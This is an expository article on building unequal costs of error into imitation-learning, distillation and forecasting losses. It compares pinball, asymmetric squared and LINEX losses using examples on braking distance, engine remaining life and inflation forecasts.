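# Encoding asymmetric costs of error in imitation and distillation objectives

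## Why equal penalties misstate one-sided harm

Imitation learning and distillation both train a model to copy something that already performs a task well, such as a human driver, a planning program or a larger model. Training adjusts the model to minimize a numerical penalty for departing from the original. The usual penalties depend on the size of a departure and not on its direction. This misstates the harm in many tasks, because an error in one direction may waste a little time while an equal error in the other direction injures someone. Researchers in statistics, operations research, robotics and language modelling have developed ways to build this difference in harm into the training penalty, or to adjust the model for it after training.

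Suppose a car's control system uses a model to predict braking distance, and brakes when the gap ahead equals the prediction. The car approaches a stationary lorry at 88 km/h and needs 40 metres to stop. If the model predicts 42 metres, the car stops 2 metres short of the lorry, but if it predicts 38 metres, the car hits the lorry at about 20 km/h. Squared error, the most common penalty for numerical predictions, is 4 in both cases.

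Traffic engineers faced the same problem when predicting signal changes for drivers. *Estimating Phase Duration for SPaT Messages* (2017) points out that absolute error treats overestimates and underestimates as equally harmful, even though a driver who expects more green time than remains may have to slam on the brakes.

### Loss, imitation, distillation and calibration

A loss function, such as squared error, assigns a penalty to each combination of prediction and outcome. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) defines this penalty in decision-theoretic terms, as the monetary or societal cost of taking a certain action when a certain outcome follows. In machine learning, the term is mostly used without this meaning. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025), practitioners choose squared error and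 cross-entropy largely because they are easy to differentiate. A loss is symmetric if it depends only on the size of an error, and asymmetric if it penalizes an error in one direction more than an equal error in the other.

Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, to act as a demonstrator does. For example, a parking controller can learn from recordings of a skilled driver. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form, treats the recordings as ordinary supervised data and trains the controller to predict the driver's steering angle from each camera image.

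Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) traces the idea to 2006 work by Buciluă and colleagues on compressing large models into small ones, and its modern form to Hinton and colleagues in 2015. In the basic version, described in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025), the teacher's soft predictions replace the usual training targets. Where a human annotator would mark a message "harmful", a teacher might give it a 0.83 probability of being harmful, and the student trains toward that soft label.

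A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among messages that a calibrated filter rates as 10% likely to be harmful, about one in ten is harmful. Calibration alone doesn't make a filter useful, since a filter that assigns every message the overall rate of harmful messages is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones.

### What the standard losses reward

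When the outcome $Y$ is uncertain, each standard loss has a best prediction $x$, found where the slope of the expected loss is zero. The expected squared error $\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2]$ has slope $2(x-\mathbb{E}[Y])$, which is zero when $x$ is the mean. The expected absolute error has slope $P(Y<x)-P(Y>x)$, which is zero when $x$ is the median, where the outcome is as likely to fall above $x$ as below it.

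Suppose the car's sensors cannot tell a wet road from a dry one. On eight approaches out of ten the road is dry and the car stops in 40 metres; on the other two it is wet and the car needs 60. A model that minimises squared error predicts the mean, 44 metres, so it is 16 metres short on every wet approach. A model that minimises absolute error predicts the median, 40 metres, and is 20 metres short. Both predictions would be the same if the lorry were a foam block, because neither loss accounts for the harm a collision would cause.

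The choice between squared and absolute error can matter even before anyone considers harm. Gneiting simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true mean, while another answered 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the constant answer had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The prices were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean, which favored a very low guess under absolute error.

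Cross-entropy, also called log loss, is the standard penalty for predicted probabilities. If an event has true probability $p$ and the model gives it $q$, the expected penalty is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

and its only minimum is at $q=p$. The best answer is the true probability. In distillation the teacher's soft label takes the place of $p$, so the best student is the one that repeats the teacher's probabilities, whatever their quality.

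One might hope that cross-entropy already protects against rare disasters, because it punishes confident mistakes so severely. Flores and colleagues show what it does with costs. Let a false alarm (a harmless case judged harmful) cost $c$, and a miss (a harmful case judged harmless) cost $1-c$. Someone for whom a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm has $c=0.1$, and does best to act whenever the probability of harm exceeds 10%. If $R(c)$ is the average cost that a user with costs $c$ would bear when relying on the model, then

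$$\text{log loss}=\int_0^1\frac{R(c)}{c(1-c)}\,dc.$$

Log loss is thus an average over every possible user. The weight $1/(c(1-c))$ grows toward both extremes, from 4 at $c=0.5$ to about 11 at $c=0.1$ and $c=0.9$. Flores and colleagues suggest that this extra sensitivity may help when one kind of error is much worse than the other. But because the weight is symmetric, users most concerned about misses count as much as those most concerned about false alarms, and the loss favors neither. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) credits the general result to Mark Schervish's 1989 work and gives the counterpart for the Brier score (squared error on probabilities), which weights every $c$ equally.

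Accuracy, the share of correct answers, corresponds to the single value $c=0.5$, which penalizes a miss and a false alarm equally. Accuracy was still the most common way to evaluate binary classifiers at two of the three 2024 machine-learning conferences that Flores and colleagues surveyed.

Symmetric losses are just as common in imitation. The driving planner in *CARE-Drive* (2026) learns from a loss that averages absolute errors in position (in metres) and heading (in radians). A waypoint one metre beyond the expert's adds as much to the loss as one a metre short of it. The method gives extra weight to scenes where the planner's driving score is lower than the expert's, so consequences affect how much each scene counts, but the direction of an error within a scene still makes no difference.

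### Why a perfect copy needs no cost weights

The choice between equal and unequal penalties doesn't matter if the copy is exact. A model that predicts 40 metres when the answer is 40 has zero loss under a symmetric penalty, and also under one that penalizes short predictions a hundred times more than long ones. More generally, Liu (2026) states in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on training predictors for the decisions they inform, that zero prediction error implies zero loss from the resulting decision. Cost weights cannot correct flaws in the original, so an exact copy of a reckless driver is reckless under any loss.

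A copy can be exact only if some model in the available class can reproduce the original, though this alone is not enough. Statisticians call the problem well-specified if such a model exists and misspecified if it doesn't. In a misspecified problem, the copy must make errors, and the loss function determines where those errors occur.

On a dry road with firm braking, the stopping distance in metres is roughly $v^2/15$, with the speed $v$ in metres per second. Suppose the model can only represent a straight line, and the training data are spread evenly over speeds from 0 to 30 m/s (108 km/h). The line with the smallest squared error is $2v-10$. At 15 m/s it predicts 20 metres when the true distance is 15, which does little harm. At 30 m/s it predicts 50 metres when the true distance is 60. The line is too short at every speed above about 85 km/h, where a collision is worst. It is still the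 best fit under least squares, which balances long errors in the middle of the range against short errors at the top.

In an example from Liu, the better fit gives the worse decisions. A traveller chooses between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and a route whose cost depends on travel conditions. A least-squares line fits the cost data much better than the alternative line, but it implies switching routes when the conditions variable is at 4, although the right switching point is near 1. The line that fits worse gives about the right switching point. Accuracy far from that point doesn't improve the decision here, but the squared-error fit uses its limited flexibility there. The older survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) makes the general point that a model can minimise its error in only one metric, and that the metrics for prediction and decision usually differ.

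In practice, distilled students very often fall short of their teachers, even when capacity is not the obstacle. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled networks into students of identical architecture, which could in principle have matched their teachers perfectly. On handwritten digits, with enough examples, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. With a larger network and a 100-class image set, agreement was far lower, even after the researchers added synthetic training images. They traced much of the gap to the difficulty of optimisation. A student much smaller than its teacher is also limited by capacity, and *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) cites experiments in which distillation fails once the difference in capacity is too large.

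Stanton and colleagues also found that a student can score better by disagreeing with its teacher. But its average accuracy may improve even as it makes more of the few errors that cause harm, and a symmetric loss does not detect this increase. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, raised the same objection to imitation, noting that most of its methods neither need nor use information about the cost of actions, so a learner that only tries to agree with the expert may choose poorly among the mistakes it cannot avoid.

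*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) provides evidence that steering a model's errors helps. It describes training a small neural network to reproduce a table of 600 million scores, which rank five possible advisories, such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict", for each encounter between two aircraft. With squared error, the network's scores were accurate, but a small error was enough to swap the two best advisories when their scores were nearly equal, and the network kept the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. Raising the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other too high increased agreement to 90–94%. This asymmetry protects the order of the advisories and doesn't represent unequal harm as such, but the result shows how much a small network can gain when its errors fall where they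 don't change which advisory it gives.

Cao and Borrelli (2026) measure something closer to harm in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*. On a simulated racing task, they alternated ordinary imitation steps with steps that pull the controller's actions back toward a safe set. The share of episodes with a violation fell from 15% to 1%, without slower lap times. At least on this task, plain imitation had evidently left many errors on the dangerous side that the controller could have avoided without slowing down.

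Other results are less impressive. In *DRIFT*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a driving planner on absolute error and found that it sometimes placed waypoints slightly outside the road. They added a penalty for leaving the road or coming close to its edge, and the overall driving score rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. The planner already stayed within the drivable area in more than 97% of cases, so there was little room for improvement. The form of the penalty may also matter, because it is constant outside the road and so gives a waypoint that has already left no gradient back towards it. The planner in *SilentWAM* (2026) first learns by imitation and is then trained further with simulator rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. Its training also includes a brief extra round of imitation with a loss on the corners of the vehicle.

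### Other meanings of "asymmetric"

This literature uses "asymmetric" in two unrelated senses, both separate from unequal costs of error, though a single system can have all three asymmetries. The first describes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which gives different values depending on whether one averages over the teacher's outputs or the student's. Neither direction includes a cost of harm. The second describes a difference in what the expert and the learner can observe. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington et al., 2020) gives the example of an expert who can see the weak ice on a frozen lake and walks safely across, and a learner that cannot see it and copies the crossing when it should have gone around. "Asymmetric distillation" has this second sense in recent work such as *Asymmetric On-Policy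 Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao et al., 2026).

### Where to put the costs, and when to lean

Unequal costs can be built into the loss, so that training produces a cautious model. Alternatively, training can aim for accurate probabilities, with the costs applied afterwards, when someone sets the threshold for action. According to Liu's tutorial, training directly on the cost of decisions can do better when the model class does not contain the truth, but it can learn more slowly from the same data when the class does.

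The other question is when a deliberately biased model is better than an accurate one. Raising the straight line for stopping distance by 10 metres gives $2v$, which is never too short at speeds up to 108 km/h. However, this multiplies the mean squared error by six. At 54 km/h it also makes the car brake 15 metres too early, which risks a collision from behind in city traffic.

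## Choosing a loss and computing the bias it implies

The 10-metre margin on the stopping-distance line came only from the line's shape, not from how bad a collision is or how uncertain the road is. An asymmetric loss accounts for both. Given how harmful each kind of error is and the spread of possible outcomes, one can calculate the prediction with the lowest expected loss. The distance between this prediction and the mean is the cautious bias, a deliberate lean toward the less harmful kind of error. Three losses are common, and they can imply quite different amounts of bias for the same task.

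### Pinball loss

Pinball loss penalizes error at a constant rate per unit, with different rates for underprediction and overprediction. If the prediction $x$ is below the outcome $Y$, the penalty is $c_{\text{under}}(Y-x)$. If it is above, the penalty is $c_{\text{over}}(x-Y)$. Economists also call this "linlin" loss because it is linear on both sides.

To find the best prediction, imagine raising $x$ by a very small amount. If the outcome lies above $x$, the shortfall shrinks and each unit of the increase saves $c_{\text{under}}$. If the outcome lies below $x$, the overshoot grows and each unit adds $c_{\text{over}}$. Write $F(x)$ for the probability that the outcome is at or below $x$. The expected cost then changes at the rate

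$$c_{\text{over}}\,F(x)-c_{\text{under}}\,\bigl(1-F(x)\bigr).$$

When $x$ is very low, $F(x)$ is close to zero and the rate is negative, so it pays to raise the prediction. As $x$ rises, the saving becomes less likely and the extra cost more likely. The two balance when

$$F(x)=\frac{c_{\text{under}}}{c_{\text{under}}+c_{\text{over}}}.$$

The best prediction is therefore a quantile, the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. That share depends only on the ratio of the cost of under-prediction to the cost of over-prediction. If the costs are equal, the share is one half and the best prediction is the median. If under-prediction is four times as costly as over-prediction, the share is 4/5 and the best prediction is the 0.8 quantile.

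*Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) traces the idea back at least to Edgeworth in 1888. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended it to regression, where the quantile depends on other variables. A linear model fitted this way leaves almost exactly the chosen share of its training points below the line. With 1,000 points, two coefficients and a level of 0.8, between 798 and 800 points fall below it.

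Suppose a quantity is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the loss is 4 per unit of under-prediction and 1 per unit of over-prediction. The best forecast is the 80th percentile, which is 0.842 standard deviations above the mean, or 108.4. If the standard deviation is 20, the best forecast is 116.8.

Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derive the expected cost of this forecast for a normal outcome with standard deviation $\sigma$ as $(c_{\text{under}}+c_{\text{over}})\,\sigma\,\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $z$ is the margin in standard deviations. With $\sigma=10$, the forecast of 108.4 has an expected cost of 14.0, which is 30% lower than the 19.9 from forecasting the mean. The reduction is still 30% when the standard deviation doubles, because both costs double. The tradeoff is that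 the forecast is too high four times out of five.

### Asymmetric squared loss

The second option squares the error and multiplies it by a weight that depends on its direction, giving $c_{\text{under}}(Y-x)^2$ for a shortfall and $c_{\text{over}}(x-Y)^2$ for an overshoot. Powell and Newey (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, developed it as an alternative to quantile regression that is much simpler to compute. Schulze Waltrup, Sobotka and colleagues (2015), in *Expectile and quantile regression*, also credit a 1976 paper by Aigner and colleagues, who used it to estimate the most a firm could produce from given inputs.

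Statisticians call the best prediction under this loss an expectile. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

$$c_{\text{under}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-x)^+\bigr]=c_{\text{over}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x-Y)^+\bigr],$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A quantile balances the probabilities of the two errors, whereas an expectile balances their average sizes. With equal costs the expectile is the mean.

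For a normal outcome and a cost ratio of 4 to 1, *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Cain and Janssen, 1995) gives a margin of 0.549 standard deviations. The best forecast in the example is then 105.5, or 111.0 with the larger spread. This forecast is the 0.8 expectile, which is easy to mistake for the 0.8 quantile, but 29% of outcomes exceed it rather than 20%. With the smaller spread, the 0.8 quantile is 108.4, and raising the expectile to that value would take a ratio of about 8.5 to 1. The difference between the two ratios grows in the tails. Schulze Waltrup and colleagues calculate that the 0.01 quantile of a normal distribution is the 0.00145 expectile, so asymmetric squared loss needs a ratio of almost 690 to 1 to produce the forecast that pinball loss produces at 99 to 1.

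On the dry-or-wet road, the car needs 40 metres to stop with probability 0.8 and 60 otherwise. Under pinball loss, the best prediction is 40 for cost ratios below four and 60 for ratios above it. Under asymmetric squared loss, the best prediction rises from 44 at equal costs to 50 at four to one and 59.2 at a hundred to one. It never reaches 60, because the square of a small shortfall is close to zero, so the car always stops at least slightly too late on the wet road. Under constant braking, impact energy is proportional to the missing distance, which pinball loss matches more closely than squared loss does.

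### LINEX loss

LINEX, short for linear-exponential, drops the fixed cost ratio. Up to a constant factor it is

$$L=e^{a(Y-x)}-a(Y-x)-1,$$

and when $a$ is positive the penalty grows almost exponentially with a shortfall and almost linearly with an overshoot. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, credits it to a 1975 paper by Varian on real-estate assessment. Zellner defines the error as forecast minus outcome, the reverse of the formula here, so in that paper a positive $a$ punishes over-forecasting. Anyone who copies a LINEX formula should check the sign.

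The slope of the expected loss is zero when $\mathbb{E}[e^{a(Y-x)}]=1$, which gives

$$x=\frac{1}{a}\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{aY}\bigr].$$

For a normally distributed outcome, this simplifies to the mean plus $a\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. With $a=0.1$ and a mean of 100, the best forecast is 105 if the standard deviation is 10 and 120 if it is 20.

With $a=0.1$, the LINEX loss from a shortfall relative to that from an overshoot of the same size depends on how large the error is. The ratio is 1.07 for errors of size 1, about 2 at size 10, 3.9 at 20, and 16 at 40. Someone who believes that falling short is "four times as bad" therefore has to specify the error size at which this holds before LINEX can represent the belief. The parameter also depends on the unit of measurement, so a value chosen for metres is wrong for feet.

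| Loss | Best prediction | Forecast, standard deviation 10 | Forecast, standard deviation 20 | Saving over forecasting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball, 4 to 1 | 0.8 quantile | 108.4 | 116.8 | 30% in both cases |
| Asymmetric squared, 4 to 1 | 0.8 expectile | 105.5 | 111.0 | 25% in both cases |
| LINEX, $a=0.1$ | mean plus $a$ times half the variance | 105 | 120 | 23%, then 69% |

Zellner pointed out that a forecaster with unequal costs for overestimates and underestimates would produce biased forecasts on purpose, and that past errors alone can't show whether a bias is deliberate or a mistake. Economists had often treated a persistent bias in forecasts as a sign of irrationality. In a 1985 study by Zarnowitz, for example, almost all the forecasters had underestimated inflation, and most had overestimated growth.

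### Why the margins grow at different rates

When the standard deviation doubles, the pinball margin doubles, from 8.4 to 16.8, but the LINEX margin quadruples, from 5 to 20. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, explains the difference by homogeneity. A loss is homogeneous if multiplying every error by a positive constant multiplies every cost by a common factor. Doubling an error on either side doubles its pinball cost and quadruples its asymmetric squared cost, so both losses are homogeneous, while LINEX is not. Under a homogeneous loss, rescaling the problem rescales the best margin by the same factor, so the margin is a fixed number of standard deviations.

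Under LINEX, the costs of a shortfall and an overshoot do not grow by a common factor. With $a=0.1$, going from an error of 20 to an error of 40 multiplies the cost of a shortfall by 11 and the cost of an overshoot by less than 3. A wider spread produces more large errors, where the asymmetry is strongest, so the margin has to grow faster than the spread. In the example, the LINEX forecast is high enough for 69% of outcomes when the standard deviation is 10 and 84% when it is 20. The pinball forecast is high enough for 80% in both cases.

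The right loss depends on how harm grows with the shortfall. If falling short by 40 is about twice as bad as falling short by 20, pinball loss describes the harm better, and LINEX will produce needlessly large margins in uncertain conditions. LINEX fits better if harm grows faster than the shortfall, as it might when a small shortage causes delay and a large one shuts a system down.

The choice of loss matters even when the judgements behind it are the same. Cain and Janssen asked an estate agent to put a cost on a series of valuation errors, then fitted pinball, asymmetric squared and LINEX losses to the answers. In both the pinball and squared fits, overvaluing a house cost nearly 1.5 times as much as undervaluing it. Their price model had a typical error of about $8,500, on houses that sold for $110,000 on average. At that level of error, the fitted pinball loss lowers the best valuation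 by about $2,070, asymmetric squared loss by $1,240 and LINEX by $770.

### Why a fixed safety margin is usually wrong

Engineers often handle unequal costs by adding a constant to an ordinary forecast, a practice that originates in Granger's *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969). When a process is Gaussian, meaning that its values at any set of times are jointly normal, the best forecast under an asymmetric loss is the mean, given everything known so far, plus a constant. For other cases, Granger recommended a constant bias as "useful, although suboptimal".

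Christoffersen and Diebold explained that the best margin is constant in a Gaussian process because the uncertainty of a forecast at a given horizon doesn't change. Many real series, however, alternate between calm and turbulent periods. They proved that if the outcome is still normal at each moment but its variance changes, the best margin depends on the loss and the current variance, so it must change too. If the outcome isn't normal, the margin can also depend on higher moments, such as skewness, the degree to which one tail is longer than the other. Both results assume that cost depends only on the error and not, for example, on the level of the outcome.

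A constant margin based on the overall variance is smaller than the best forecast's margin in turbulent periods and larger in calm ones. In a calm enough period, a forecast with this constant margin can do worse than one with no margin.

The mean-100 example shows how this happens. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 on half the days and 20 on the other half, with pinball costs of four to one. The overall standard deviation is 14.6, which suggests a constant margin of 12.3. The expected costs are:

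| Day | No margin | Constant margin of 12.3 | Margin matched to the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (standard deviation 5) | 10.0 | 12.3 | 7.0 |
| Turbulent (standard deviation 20) | 39.9 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| Average | 24.9 | 20.5 | 17.5 |

On calm days, the constant margin produces an average loss 23% higher than ignoring the asymmetry does. Over all days, it still achieves more than half of the possible reduction in loss, which supports Granger's description of it as "useful". Part of the remaining loss comes from treating the mixture of days as one normal distribution. The best constant margin is about 8, but even that lowers the average loss only to 19.8. To do better, the forecaster has to know which kind of day it is.

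Knowing the variance may not be enough either. The stopping distances on the dry-or-wet road have a mean of 44 metres and a standard deviation of 8. If pinball loss weights a shortfall nine times as heavily as an overshoot, the best prediction is the 0.9 quantile. That would be 54.3 metres for a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, but here it is 60. A car that uses the normal formula therefore brakes 14 metres early on every dry approach and still hits the lorry on every wet one.

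This is a reason to train a model on the asymmetric loss, or to have it predict the spread as well as the mean, rather than add a constant afterwards. A network trained with pinball loss can learn a wide margin for rain and a narrow one for dry asphalt, but only if its inputs contain some indication of rain.

### The losses as training objectives

The best prediction under a loss is defined for a known distribution. Training uses a finite sample, possibly with faulty records, and moves the model toward that prediction in steps set by the gradient of the loss. The three losses differ more in training than their formulas might suggest.

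Under pinball loss, shortfalls of 100 and 10 produce gradients of the same size with respect to the prediction, because the slope is constant on each side of zero error. Under asymmetric squared loss, the larger shortfall's gradient is 10 times as large. Under LINEX with $a=0.1$, it is about 12,800 times as large, so a single extreme example can dominate a training step.

A drawback of pinball loss is that its pull on the prediction stays constant as the prediction approaches its target, then changes abruptly at zero error. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, published in 2026, uses pinball loss at level 0.98 to fit the upper edge of data on what language models can do. At this level, a point above the fitted curve pulls 49 times as hard as a point below it. The fit uses a version of the loss that is smoothed near zero error and almost unchanged elsewhere.

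*Reframing Video Inverse Tone Mapping as Blind Posterior Inference via Latent Luminance* (2026) uses asymmetric squared loss, which estimates expectiles, instead of pinball loss. It describes a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, for restoring the brightness range of ordinary video. The model already trained on squared error, and pinball gradients would have been on a different scale from the rest of the objective. Switching to asymmetric squared loss only changed the weights on the two sides and took two lines of code. This is a strong practical reason for a team with a working squared-error pipeline to choose expectiles.

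Outliers, however, are a reason to choose pinball loss. Suppose one record in a thousand in the mean-100 example is 1,000, while the rest follow the normal distribution with standard deviation 10. The 0.8 quantile stays at 108.4, the 0.8 expectile moves from 105.5 to 107.5, and the LINEX prediction jumps from 105 to 931. Koenker explains that quantiles are stable because they are local. Moving outcomes that lie above a quantile doesn't change it, as long as none of them crosses it. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) likewise recommends pinball over squared loss for data with extreme observations.

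This stability is useful if the record of 1,000 came from a failed sensor, because the model should then ignore it. But if the record is a real disaster, training with pinball loss at four to one won't prepare the model for it, and the prediction would be the same if the reading were 10,000. The expectile responds to the size of rare losses, which is part of its appeal in finance. However, it requires the outcome to have a finite mean, as Holzmann and Klar note. LINEX has a much stricter requirement. If the dangerous tail is heavier than exponential, as in a lognormal distribution, the expected loss is infinite for every prediction, so no prediction is best.

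High cost ratios also require a lot of data. At 999 to 1, expected pinball loss is minimized by the 0.999 quantile, which only one outcome in a thousand exceeds. More than a third of samples of 1,000 contain no such outcome. For a normally distributed outcome, the standard large-sample formula implies that estimating the 0.99 quantile as precisely as the 0.8 quantile takes about 7 times as much data, and the 0.999 quantile about 43 times as much.

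Schulze Waltrup and colleagues simulated samples of 1,000 from three distributions to test estimates of extreme quantiles and expectiles. Direct estimates of quantiles at levels close to 1 were biased, while estimates of the corresponding expectiles remained stable. Expectiles make better use of a small sample because they use each observation's distance from the estimate as well as which side it falls on. However, Lee, Ullah and Wang (2018), in *The Second-order Asymptotic Properties of Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation*, found that the finite-sample bias of expectile estimates grows as the asymmetry gets stronger.

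When a model fits several quantiles at once to a small sample, the fitted curves can also cross. For some inputs, the predicted 0.98 quantile is then higher than the 0.99 quantile, which is impossible for true quantiles. In simulations by Schulze Waltrup and colleagues, with 199 normally distributed observations per data set, this pair crossed 593 times in 1,000 data sets, compared with 27 times for the matching expectiles. One remedy is to estimate a fine grid of expectiles and convert it into quantiles. For samples of 199, the converted estimates were mostly more accurate than direct ones but required more computation.

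Neural networks can ease the shortage by using the same internal features to predict every quantile level. *Beyond MSE* (2026) trains such a network to forecast rain on several pinball losses together, with the largest weight on the central estimate and smaller weights on the upper quantiles. Data on ordinary rainfall therefore helps train the features used to predict downpours, but the final step from those features to an upper quantile still depends on the few downpours in the data.

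## Setting the cost ratio

All the losses in the previous section assume a known ratio for how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Cain and Janssen obtained this ratio by asking an estate agent. Other researchers use a conventional ratio, infer one from experts' past behavior, or calculate one from the consequences of each error. These methods can give very different ratios for the same task, and each has a weakness that more data will not remove.

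### Stipulating a ratio

Airlines want to know an engine's remaining useful life, the number of flight cycles it can complete before it fails. A late prediction, which overestimates the remaining life, risks a failure in flight. An early one means scrapping parts that still had some use in them. Researchers compare prediction methods on C-MAPSS, a set of simulated engine histories from NASA, with a score that charges more for late predictions. If $d$ is the predicted life minus the true life in cycles, each engine adds

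$$s(d)=\begin{cases}e^{d/10}-1 & \text{if } d\ge 0 \text{ (late)}\\ e^{-d/13}-1 & \text{if } d<0 \text{ (early)}\end{cases}$$

to the total, so lower totals are better. *FedCMAPSS* (2026), a benchmark for training such predictors without pooling their owners' data, treats this score as standard in the field.

| Error in cycles | Penalty if late | Penalty if early | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.3 |
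| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 147 | 46 | 3.2 |

The score's cost ratio therefore grows with the size of the error. The score penalizes late errors 1.3 times as heavily as early ones when both are tiny, and over three times as heavily when both are 50 cycles. A 50-cycle late error on one engine adds as much to the total as 20-cycle late errors on 23 engines.

For errors of ordinary size, the score rewards little caution. Suppose an engine's remaining life, given the sensor readings, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 13 cycles. The prediction with the lowest expected score is then only about 3 cycles below the mean, and it is late for 40% of engines. Predicting below the mean by this amount reduces the expected score by 6.5%, whereas cutting the standard deviation from 17.5 cycles to 13 while still predicting the mean reduces it by 56%.

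Models from 2026 fit this pattern. Abdullah (2026), in *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model*, trained a network directly on the NASA score and tested it on 100 simulated engines. Its total score (lower is better) was 922, against about 980 for a comparison network trained on squared error. Its root-mean-square error was 17.5 cycles, against about 16.3. That would be a 6% better score for a 7% larger error, but other figures in the paper make the gain doubtful. The predictions were 1.1 cycles late on average, whereas for normally distributed errors of this size the score would be best if predictions averaged about 5 cycles early. The discussion section also gives the same model's score as 1,167 and presents it as an improvement on 980, although it is worse.

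Ürgen and Altınel (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance*, trained a much smaller network on ordinary squared error and did better on both measures, with a root-mean-square error of 13.3 cycles and a score of 320 on the same 100 engines. The two networks differ in design and in how much of each engine's history they use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. It does show that a model can get a low NASA score without a strong bias toward early predictions, since this one's were early by only 0.12 cycles on average. Ürgen and Altınel describe its predictions as risk-averse, partly because it tends to underestimate the life of the healthier engines. But with an average error close to zero, it presumably overestimates the life of the more worn engines, where a late prediction is most dangerous.

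Mountasir, Lafabregue and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *A Methodology for Graphical Comparison of Regression Models*. They trained two identical networks with asymmetric squared loss on 10,000 synthetic records of industrial machines. One loss penalized overestimating the remaining life about six times as much as underestimating it, and the other about twice as much. The network with the larger ratio was more accurate, with a mean absolute error of 20.5 against 25.6 and a root-mean-square error of 32.9 against 33.6. The difference in root-mean-square error is odd, because the milder loss is closer to squared error and should do better on that measure given enough data and training. Both networks trained for only 20 passes through the data, and neither explained more than 14% of the variation in remaining life. No network was trained with equal penalties, so the experiment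 can't show how either asymmetric loss compares with a symmetric one.

Another conventional score implies quite different costs. It comes from a 2012 data challenge run by the IEEE, an engineering association, and measures errors as percentages of the remaining life. In the version that *SARNet* (2025) uses, a perfect prediction earns 1 point, and the points halve for every 5% by which a prediction is late or every 20% by which it is early. Small late errors therefore lose points four times as fast as small early ones. As errors grow, the scores for late and early predictions both approach zero, so the ratio between the points lost falls to 1.9 for errors of 20% and 1.2 for errors of 50%, whereas the ratio in NASA's score starts lower and rises.

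Neither formula includes the price of an overhaul or the chance that an overdue engine fails. A shared convention lets researchers compare their methods, but an airline that trained a model with it would adopt a ratio unrelated to its own costs.

### Inferring a ratio from past forecasts

Experts may weigh errors unequally without stating a ratio. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005) introduced a way to recover the ratio from a record of forecasts and outcomes. The method reverses the calculation in the previous section by assuming that the forecasts were the best available and finding the ratio that would make them so.

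Under pinball loss, where a ratio of 4 to 1 leads to the 0.8 quantile, a forecaster who was too high in 80 quarters out of 100 behaved as if under-prediction were four times as costly as over-prediction. Under asymmetric squared loss, the sizes of the errors matter instead of their number:

$$\frac{c_{\text{under}}}{c_{\text{over}}}=\frac{\text{total over-prediction}}{\text{total under-prediction}}.$$

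If the over-predictions add up to 40 percentage points and the under-predictions to 10, the ratio is again 4 to 1.

An earlier draft of the paper, *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002), also describes how to test whether the forecaster used information well. The analyst repeats the estimate, weighting each error by something the forecaster could have known at the time, such as the previous error or a survey of other forecasters. A forecaster who used that information properly should have about the same ratio each time. If the ratios differ by more than chance allows, no single ratio can justify the errors. Allowing for unequal costs significantly changed the results of rationality tests on IMF and OECD forecasts of government budget deficits.

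*Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts* (Capistrán Carmona, 2005) applied the method to the inflation forecasts that US Federal Reserve staff make before each meeting on interest rates. From 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979, the forecasts tended to be too low. From then until 1998 they were too high by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points on average, depending on how far ahead the staff were forecasting. Earlier researchers had found no bias, because their data ended in 1991 and the errors from the two periods roughly cancelled.

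In a working paper, Capistrán Carmona estimated that under-predicting inflation cost the Federal Reserve four times as much as over-predicting it during the 76 quarters from 1979. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 2.4 to 9. In the earlier period, under-prediction appeared to cost only a third as much as over-prediction, but that estimate uses just 41 observations and its range runs from almost zero to 0.9. The abstract of the journal version, *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts* (Capistrán, 2008), describes the same two biases and the same reversal of costs more tentatively and gives no ratios.

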